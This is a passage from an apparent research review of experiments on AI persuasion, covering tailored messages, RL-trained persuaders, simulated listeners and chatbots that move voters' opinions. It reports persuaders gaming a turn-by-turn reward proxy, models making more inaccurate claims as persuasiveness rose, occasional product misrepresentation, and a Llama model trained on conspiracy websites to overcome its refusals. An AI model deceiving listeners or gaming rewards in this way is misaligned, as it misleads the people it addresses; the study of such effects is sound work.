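reward for a turn = (belief after the turn − belief before it) / 2

Qwen3-4B tried to persuade the larger Qwen3-14B, which played a listener with a hidden reason to resist, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. In 120 new scenarios about health, money, work, education and relationships, a model trained only on the final decision won full agreement 24.2% of the time. Adding another model's rating of its strategy to the reward raised this to 35.8%, and adding the turn-by-turn reward as well raised it to 52.5%. Most of the last gain came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Outright refusals also rose, from about 4% to 9%.

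The trained model opened with a question about the listener's concerns in about 80% of conversations, then moved to concrete plans and requests for a commitment. A campaign chatbot could use the same approach to learn a listener's concerns and tailor its message to them, without buying any data. But the experiment did not show how much the tailoring itself helped, because it had no version that asked the questions and then ignored the answers.

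The turn-by-turn reward is also a proxy, and it worked poorly when weighted too heavily. Used alone, it produced full agreement in only 19.2% of conversations. When Liu and colleagues doubled its weight in the combined reward, full agreement fell from 52.5% to 30.0%, although the listener's measured beliefs moved just as far. The persuader had learned to make the listener more receptive without getting it to agree. The proxy would be harder to obtain with human listeners. A campaign can't read a voter's probabilities from a discarded copy of the conversation, and a voter would notice being asked three questions after every message.

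Zeng and colleagues tested tailoring more directly in their simulated charity appeals. They trained the system with and without its running estimate of the donor's personality, which covered 32 traits, and including the estimate raised the total reward. But Mistral-7B, which played the donor, had no fixed personality. The system inferred one from whatever the donor had just written, so the estimate may have helped just by summarising the conversation. The result is therefore only weak evidence that matching an appeal to a real person's character would raise more money.

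Some training described as persuasive has no listener who responds to the model. In *PersuaRL*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to sell motor insurance, rewarding it for relevance, variety, fit with the customer's intent, and persuasiveness as rated by another model. The customer's next line came from a prepared dialogue regardless of what the agent wrote, so the reward did not depend on anyone changing their mind.

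### Whether simulated listeners respond like people

Researchers can check simulated listeners against Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight language models took the poster's role and judged each reply separately. The models were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

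Simulated listeners can be easier or harder to persuade than people. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about three fifths of those that had succeeded. GPT-4o-mini, which played the audience in *Moloch's Bargain*, matched the human posters' judgements least closely and tended to be too hard to persuade.

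The models' preferences among messages differ from people's, and this matters more for training than the difference in how easily they are persuaded. If a listener is uniformly too easy to persuade, the message that works best on people still works best on it. But the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility, and they favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded better to new material. A persuader trained against such a listener would learn to cite credentials and repeat the other side's vocabulary, and might never discover some of the appeals that work on people.

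The eight models also agreed with one another far more than with the human posters. This weakens a common defence of simulation, which is to test the trained persuader on a model that did not play the listener in training. Liu and colleagues' model won full agreement from 75% of listeners played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, so it had learned more than the quirks of Qwen, but it may still have learned quirks that language models share. ChangeMyView is an unusual test, however, because its users have invited others to change their minds and the models had no information about them beyond the post.

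*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines how opinions change during a conversation. People argued with GPT-5 and reported their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted part of the way back. Ordinary simulated listeners did not reproduce these patterns. Another language model scored conversations for how human the listener seemed, giving real people 80 out of 100 and ordinary simulated listeners about 64.

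Moore and colleagues then built a listener that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs and updates them after each argument. It scored 81 for how human it seemed to a language model, though such judgments are an uncertain guide. The most effective persuaders differed between the two kinds of listener. An ordinary simulated listener moved towards the position of a deliberately naive persuader, while the new one moved slightly away. Training against the ordinary listener would therefore have rewarded arguments that were counterproductive with the better simulation.

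### Trained models and human readers

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that some of what a model learns from simulated customers carries over to real ones, at least for short descriptions of electronics. The close match is partly luck, since with so few people the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. Participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and didn't buy anything.

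The test provides almost no evidence about deception, because with 49 products and a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, participants would have seen about one misleading description from the trained model. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to spot a fabrication and judge the seller less favourably for it, while a simulated customer may not. They didn't run a human test for elections or social media.

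In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported a larger experiment, with 835 American participants and ten political issues. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model in three stages and tested it after each one. The original model refused to write persuasive text, so the first stage trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. The second used examples of persuasive arguments. The third, preference optimisation, used pairs of arguments for the same claim and taught the model to favour the one that had changed readers' ratings more. Participants gave their opinion before and after reading each text.

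The second stage raised average opinion change from 0.103 after the conspiracy training to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The third stage raised it to 0.185, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A neutral text produced a change of 0.056. GPT-4, instructed to persuade and given the same personal profiles as the other models, produced 0.055.

This supports the simulations' finding that training can make a small model more persuasive, and shows that the effect holds with real readers. It does not support the further claim that rewarding success adds to what a model learns from good examples. Preference optimisation made no detectable difference, although it is the stage closest to a campaign's feedback loop because it favours messages that worked over messages that didn't.

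But the study is too small to rule out a useful gain. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the third stage runs from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.06, and the upper end is more than three quarters of the second stage's gain. The third stage also reused arguments from the second and tested no new messages, whereas a feedback loop would keep testing new ones. The reward model trained on human opinion change, described below with the conversation experiments, comes closer to such a loop.

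Other reasons for caution are that Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study and that their two analyses conflict. The simple averages show no difference between GPT-4 and the neutral text, but a supplementary regression that accounts for people's initial opinions puts GPT-4 ahead. Random assignment should have made the groups similar enough for the two methods to give similar results. Every model also tailored its texts to the reader's profile, so the experiment cannot show whether tailoring helped.

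## Experiments with single tailored messages

Researchers test what tailoring adds by varying it, usually in experiments that show each person one short message. Participants first answer questions about their age, politics or personality. They then read a tailored, untailored or deliberately mismatched message, chosen at random, and give their opinion of the issue, the product or the message.

Tailored messages can reasonably be expected to be more persuasive. According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026), earlier research suggests that a message aligned with people's traits can seem more relevant to them and prompt them to relate it to themselves. Whether a tailored message is more persuasive in practice depends a great deal on what it is compared with.

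### Why the comparison group decides the answer

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts compared all three kinds of message in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. In July 2023, 8,587 Americans reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, party and religion. GPT-4 then wrote most of them an argument of about 200 words for one of four policy positions. Its prompt contained up to nine of the reader's real attributes, up to nine wrong ones, or none. When given attributes, GPT-4 was instructed not to let the reader see that it was using them.

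The table shows, in percentage points, how much more readers supported each position than a control group who read nothing. The bottom row gives more weight to the issues with more precise estimates.

| Issue | Written for the wrong attributes | Written for the right attributes | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
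| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| All four | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

On NATO, messages written for the right attributes did 4.66 points better than messages written for the wrong ones. They also did 2.75 points worse than messages written for nobody. Both differences were statistically significant, and they are compatible because the advantage over a mismatched message has two parts:

matched − mismatched = (matched − untailored) + (untailored − mismatched)

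4.66 = −2.75 + 7.41

Messages tailored to the recipient scored 2.75 lower than the untailored message, and messages tailored to the wrong person scored 7.41 lower. Without the untailored message, researchers would have seen only the 4.66 difference between the two kinds of tailored message and concluded that tailoring worked.

Across all four issues, tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than untailored ones, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. This is compatible with a benefit of half a point, as in the earlier worked example, but not with one of 2 or 3 points. Each extra attribute in the prompt added an average of 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

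Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to everyone. GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups believe. Or its training may have led it to produce one typical opinion per group, so that a message meant for a Democrat reads like a caricature of what Democrats think.

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) offers some support for the last idea. It audited climate messages written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. The models tended to write assertively for men and young people, and with more warmth and hedging for women and older people. The differences grew when the prompt also specified a theme and a region. The audit did not test the messages on readers, so it is still a guess that stereotyping makes them less persuasive.

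The tailoring in the GPT-4 experiment may also have been too weak to make a difference. Readers of tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to say that the message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves.

### Ads matched to personality

Most of the early studies that reported a benefit did not include an untailored message for comparison. They usually relied on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) covers seven studies with 1,788 people in total. GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote the messages from very short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "reserved and quiet".

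In the first study, 120 people compared an ad written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and did the same for three other traits. The more extraverted, open or conscientious they were, the more they preferred the ad written for people high in that trait. Agreeableness made no clear difference. Across all seven studies, 20 of 33 tests showed a significant effect of tailoring. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether matching helped or mismatching hurt, because people were comparing a matched ad with a mismatched one.

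In Matz and colleagues' paper, only the last study included generic ads. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to whichever of three traits was most extreme in that person. When only the first ad that people saw for each product was counted, the tailored Rome ads scored 0.43 points higher than generic ones on a seven-point scale. People who read the tailored ads also said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who read generic ones. For the sneakers, neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that there is more to tailor in an ad for a holiday than in one for shoes.

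Matching may not explain the Rome result, because nobody in that study saw an ad tailored to the wrong trait. Mentioning any personality in the prompt might have produced a better ad than the generic prompt did. In the published examples, the generic ad is the shortest and ends in a row of hashtags. The researchers had hoped to use people's full profiles, but ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait, so they used a single trait instead.

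Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied political ads in the UK. Participants each rated the persuasiveness of ten ads from 1 to 5 and filled in a questionnaire on openness. A separate model had estimated how well each ad would suit open-minded people. With real Facebook ads, the rating fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for every standard deviation of distance between the reader's openness and the ad's. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness, and tested each model's versions on about 800 people. The effect was 0.01 for GPT-3, which was just short of significance, and 0.03 for ChatGPT, which was significant.

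Only the ChatGPT prompt included an instruction to make the ad slightly more persuasive to the target group, so this may not be evidence that better models are better at tailoring.

Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but argue that they could matter at scale. In their simulation, perfect matching persuaded 2,490 more people per 100,000 than a typical mismatch did. They compare this figure with the narrow margins that decide elections. But "persuaded" means scoring the ad above the midpoint of the scale, and somebody can find an ad persuasive without changing their vote. The comparison is again with mismatched ads, so a campaign that now sends everyone a good generic ad should expect a smaller gain.

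*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared how ads scored with their intended readers and with other people. Each of 400 people rated one of four one-line ads for an invented phone. GPT-3.5's ad for people high in openness scored 4.14 out of 5 among those people and 3.71 among everyone else. Its ad for people high in neuroticism scored slightly lower among its intended readers, but the difference was not significant. Researchers can randomly assign ads but not personalities, so the openness ad might have scored higher with its intended readers just because open-minded people are keener on new phones.

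Meguellati and colleagues also had 800 people choose between untailored ads made by newer AI models and ads made by people. Participants chose the AI ads 59.1% of the time. This doesn't show that untailored ads work better than tailored ones, because the models, the images and the measure had all changed.

### Ratings and changed opinions

Apart from the sums of money, all these personality results are ratings of the message. Carrella and colleagues also used ratings, and found an advantage for personality-targeted political ads in three studies of 432 to 669 people each, according to an abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website. The field experiments with personality-targeted Facebook ads described below recorded behaviour instead.

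Chen and colleagues object to such ratings, as noted earlier, but Simchon and colleagues defend them with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. Ratings therefore account for about 17% of the variation in those outcomes (0.41 squared). That is enough to separate strong messages from weak ones on average, but ratings are unreliable for judging a small difference between two versions of the same message.

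In one study by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw one version of an iPhone ad and one version of a politician's climate speech. They rated messages matched to them as more effective, but matching didn't significantly increase how much they were willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that GPT-4 had barely tailored the political messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's study, and that simple demographic facts were too limited a basis for tailoring compared with the psychological traits in their own work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that the tailoring was slight and said they had never claimed tailoring could not work. They rejected the point about demographics, because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns have on file. Matz and colleagues' participants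 had filled in a 30-item personality questionnaire, whereas a campaign would usually have to infer those traits and would sometimes send people a message that didn't match their personality.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also measured changes in opinion. In May 2024, they ran two experiments testing whether GPT-4 could shift people's views, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to their earlier survey answers, and others had one of two kinds of conversation with the model. Each approach moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one.

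Argyle and colleagues say their design could detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. They also had GPT-4o summarise each message's main argument in a sentence. The summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped, although the full texts were recognisably different. GPT-4 had mostly reworded the same arguments for different people. This suited the researchers' aim of separating the effect of customisation from that of argument quality, but it leaves open whether giving people different arguments would work better.

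### Donations and replies to abuse

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured small donations of real money. In each of two experiments, around 650 Americans saw six short posts appealing for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone with the opposite traits.

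Tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, participants gave each tailored post an average of 13.7% of their bonus, compared with 11.1% for each generic post and 11.0% for each mismatched one. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent. Everyone saw all six posts on one page, so the result shows which appeals people favoured, but tailoring may not have increased the total they gave.

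Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. In the first experiment, behavioural science students and graduates wrote for all sorts of people. This explanation cannot apply to GPT-4.5, because the researchers reused its posts from the first experiment. The donation figures also combine the results for human and AI posts.

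In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts 4.94 and its mismatched posts 4.55. In these ratings, the whole advantage of tailored over mismatched posts came from a penalty for addressing the wrong person, as with GPT-4 on NATO, whereas in the donations nearly all of it came from a benefit of tailoring. Posts with higher ratings did tend to receive more money, but the benefit of tailoring appeared only in donations, whereas in Matz and colleagues' study an effect had appeared in ratings but not in money.

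For human-written posts, mismatching did not significantly change the ratings. Perhaps GPT-4.5 adapted its posts more heavily than people did, which would make a wrong guess more obvious. A charity with unreliable data would then do better to send a generic appeal, as Caffier and colleagues recommend.

Tailoring can also draw on what someone has just said. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, reply to 128 toxic Reddit comments to try to calm the commenters down. Nearly 4,800 people judged samples from seven versions. One version received the preceding messages in the thread and ten of the commenter's past comments. Judges who saw only the toxic comment and the reply thought this version more suitable, and more likely to persuade the commenter, than a version given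 only the toxic comment. Judges who also saw the context rated a version given the thread but not the commenter's history as significantly more likely to persuade the commenter. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for tailoring to the conversation than for tailoring to the person.

Four other tailored versions did worse than the untailored one, but probably not because of the tailoring. One of them received the same context as the successful version and differed only in its extra training on Reddit comments and examples of replies to hate speech. After that training, 91% of its replies did not call on the author to behave differently.

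The judges were also predicting how someone else would react, and such predictions can be wrong. Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which an LLM replied to real hateful posts. Replies adapted to the post could increase toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posting.

### What would reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement disappears when mismatched messages are set aside. When AI wrote the messages and the alternative was untailored, tailoring clearly helped for the trip to Rome and, with human posts mixed in, for the second set of donations. It had no clear benefit for the sneakers, the first set of donations or either of the GPT-4 studies of political opinion. The record is mixed and much weaker than one would expect from 20 significant results out of 33.

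The second donation experiment found a larger effect of tailoring on real donations than ratings had shown. The effect should have been smaller if ratings simply exaggerated the benefits of tailoring, so the choice of outcome explains less than it first appears to.

The kind of personal data could matter, as Teeny and Matz argue, but none of these experiments compared how far people's opinions moved when a model had demographic facts about some of them and personality scores for others. The model could matter too, but the newest one to write tailored messages in these experiments was GPT-4.5, from 2025, so they cannot show whether later models write them better.

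In all the AI experiments, the model predicted from general knowledge what an extravert or a Republican would like. Ben Tappin and colleagues instead measured how people responded to ads, in a 2023 study described by MIT News. They showed video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, and trained a model on the responses to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then tested the model on over 5,000 other people, who saw the ad the model selected for them, the ad that had performed best overall, or an ad chosen at random.

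Targeting on a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. The best ad is a much harder baseline to beat than the generic messages in the AI experiments, which nobody had tested beforehand. The gain is also far larger than the roughly 17% that perfect tailoring added in the earlier worked example, but it varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a different kind of campaign. The ads were finished videos, so the study tested microtargeting and not the writing of new messages. Still, it suggests that an LLM might tailor messages better if it learned from people's responses, as Clogger would, instead of relying on assumptions about them.

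An experiment to settle the matter would pit messages tailored in this way against the best of many tested generic messages, and would include mismatched messages to check that the match was responsible. It would need to be large. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the formula used earlier for votes gives the number needed to detect a 1-point benefit:

people per arm = 2 × (2.80 × 30 / 1)² ≈ 14,000

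Hackenburg and Margetts had about 1,400 people in their untailored arm, spread over four issues, and asked for their opinions only after the message. Also asking before it could cut the required sample by four fifths, as in the earlier example, to about 2,800 people per arm.

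## Experiments with persuasive conversations

In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with GPT-4 moved opinion no further than a written message, even though only the chatbot could answer people's objections. A much larger set of experiments found that conversation was more persuasive, and also measured how much feedback and personal data add to the effect.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the position again. Conversations lasted seven turns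 and nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 pp compared with a control group, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 pp more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 pp and the conversation by 3.6 pp more. Argyle and colleagues could have detected differences of this size, so their smaller sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement. But they tested only two issues, and conversation may have added less on those.

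### Choosing each reply with a reward model

Hackenburg and colleagues built part of the feedback loop described earlier, using people's real changes of opinion as the reward. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to serve as the reward model, which predicted from any point in a conversation how far the person's opinion would move. In the later experiments, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

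How much this method gains depends on how good the predictions are and how much the candidates differ. If the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve, then for 12 candidates:

average gain per reply = 1.63 × accuracy × spread

Accuracy is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and spread is the standard deviation of the true effects. The best of 12 random draws lies 1.63 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 lies 1.87 above it. The returns from writing more candidates therefore diminish quickly.

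The reward model increased the persuasive effect of two open models, which anyone can download and retrain, by 2.32 pp from a baseline of 7.3 pp. The effect of the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 to 9 pp, so it was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

The gain was much smaller for models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had already trained heavily. It averaged 0.63 pp (about zero in the second experiment and 0.80 pp in the third), compared with an effect of 9.8 pp without the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which makes the spread in the formula smaller. They also think a better system could gain more, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy.

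Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.26 pp, which was not significant. Dalmiere and colleagues had found the reverse, that good examples helped and rewarding success did not. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so it had a lot to learn from good arguments, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and follow instructions to persuade.

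This is the strongest evidence so far that feedback from real people makes a chatbot more persuasive. It isn't a full RL loop, because the reward model only selected replies without changing the chatbot, and its training ended before the test began. A system that kept training might become more persuasive, but with a greater risk of exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### What personal data added

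Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using information about the participant. In the first experiment, they gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the second, they trained chatbots on conversations that came with this information plus nine other facts, including age, education, party and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, they gave the same information to the reward model so that it could pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

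Across all methods, personal data added 0.43 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. The table compares this with the other ways of making the chatbots more persuasive, using baselines from Hackenburg and colleagues' final manuscript.

| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect without it (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 | 52% |
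| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Instruction to provide information | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Reward model, companies' own models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |

In this experiment, tailoring does seem to have helped a little. The comparison was with a chatbot that had no personal data, so mismatched messages that persuade less can't have inflated the benefit. The sample was also large enough to detect an effect that most of the single-message experiments would have missed.

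However, the chatbots without personal data could still respond to what people wrote. The 0.43 pp is the effect of adding a profile to a conversation that already adapts to the person, and the effect of adapting at all could be larger. Comparing conversations with messages can't isolate that effect either, because conversations also gave people more to read.

These experiments also did not test whether a system could learn about one person over a campaign, as Clogger is supposed to do. The personal data came from a single questionnaire, and the reward model was trained on other people's conversations. Clogger would record which arguments a voter had ignored in March and try different ones in June. That record might be more useful than age and party, but it would build up slowly, since each person can change their mind only so many times. The 0.43 pp is therefore not an upper limit on what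 such a system could gain.

### What the 81.2% figure compares

The best-known evidence for tailoring in conversation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

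GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. This compares it with human opponents who had no personal data. It is easy to misquote the figure as the benefit of personalisation, but it combines two changes: replacing a human with GPT-4, and giving GPT-4 the data. Odds ratios multiply, so the two can be separated:

1.812 = 1.219 × 1.487

GPT-4 without personal data had 21.9% higher odds than a human, and adding the data raised GPT-4's odds by a further 48.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. Salvi and colleagues originally reported the second as significant, with a p-value of 0.04, because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (September 2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 and a confidence interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. They now say this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped. Human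 opponents did slightly worse with the data than without it, though this could be chance.

The 81.2% rise is in the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The number of people persuaded rises by a smaller percentage. If 30% of people would have moved past a given point on the scale after debating a human, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a chance of 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points. An earlier version of the work, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported an 81.7% rise in odds in a study of 820 people, also compared with human opponents.

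The corrected result is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' small effect, because its confidence interval includes gains close to zero, but it is also compatible with a much larger effect. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, so it had to be selective about its arguments, which may have made tailoring more useful than usual.

### Persuasion through information

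Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others included telling stories and showing that other people agreed. The most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction.

Two strategies that adapt to the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing links the position to the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Liu and colleagues' trained persuader had similarly learned to open with questions, because this worked on simulated listeners. The tasks were different, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that strategies learned from simulations will work on people.

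Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each conversation. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more opinion change. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. But it doesn't seem to explain the reward model's success. With the reward model, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 pp each would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. The reward model must have been selecting for something else as well, perhaps better claims.

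When the models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of all the claims it checked as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, accuracy was 62% when it was instructed to use information and 78% otherwise. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

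The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the experiments, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Even so, the combination of model, training and instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to persuade best moved opinion by 15.9 pp, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, a chatbot like this isn't offering purely rational persuasion, even though it appears to argue from evidence.

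The instruction to use information doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models and found no overall benefit. It lowered GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 pp and made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. Some models may already use many facts without being told to, and others may become tedious when pushed. The finding is evidence against the idea that one persuasion strategy works for every model. It is weaker evidence against the importance of information, because being told to use information is not the same as making more claims.

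### Voters, advertisements and champion debaters

Opinions about policies are often weakly held, so changing someone's choice of candidate is a harder test. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). After about six minutes with the Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres put this at about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020 (*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, 2025).

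Effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025, where the chatbots moved opposition voters by up to 10 points. Rand told the AFP news agency that roughly one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). These were stated intentions, and nobody knows how many of the changes lasted until election day. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. That makes the experiment less like a real campaign, but it shows that a chatbot can change people's minds even when they know it is trying to.

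Chen, Kalla and Le object to comparisons with ads from other experiments, because the participants and conditions differ. In August 2025, they therefore tested chatbots and a video ad in the same experiment, on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The ad raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 pp. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 pp on average, ranging from 18.8 pp for Grok 4 to 22.4 pp for Claude Sonnet 4. In their group's earlier work, an older Claude model had done no better than ads.

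On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the ad blank. The researchers instead used the earlier study's result for the same kind of ad, adjusted for differences between the samples. The chatbots again had the larger effect, at 13.6 pp compared with 5.9 pp for the ad. These figures aren't directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, because they measure the share of people who support a policy, not the average movement on a scale. The ads also lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words. A campaign would have to weigh the chatbots' larger effect against the difficulty of getting people to reply to them.

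The most demanding comparison is between AI and skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several recent models with five groups of human persuaders, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. One group consisted of elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

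| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

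The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 percentage points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. Once the researchers accounted for that number, being an AI made no significant difference.

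This fits the earlier finding about information, and it is better evidence because the researchers changed the AI's output directly. However, they reduced speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The rules also suited the AI in some ways, because everyone had to communicate by text and nobody could paste in prepared material, as a human campaigner normally would.

Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People may know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still not notice when it misleads them.

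### From opinions to signatures and donations

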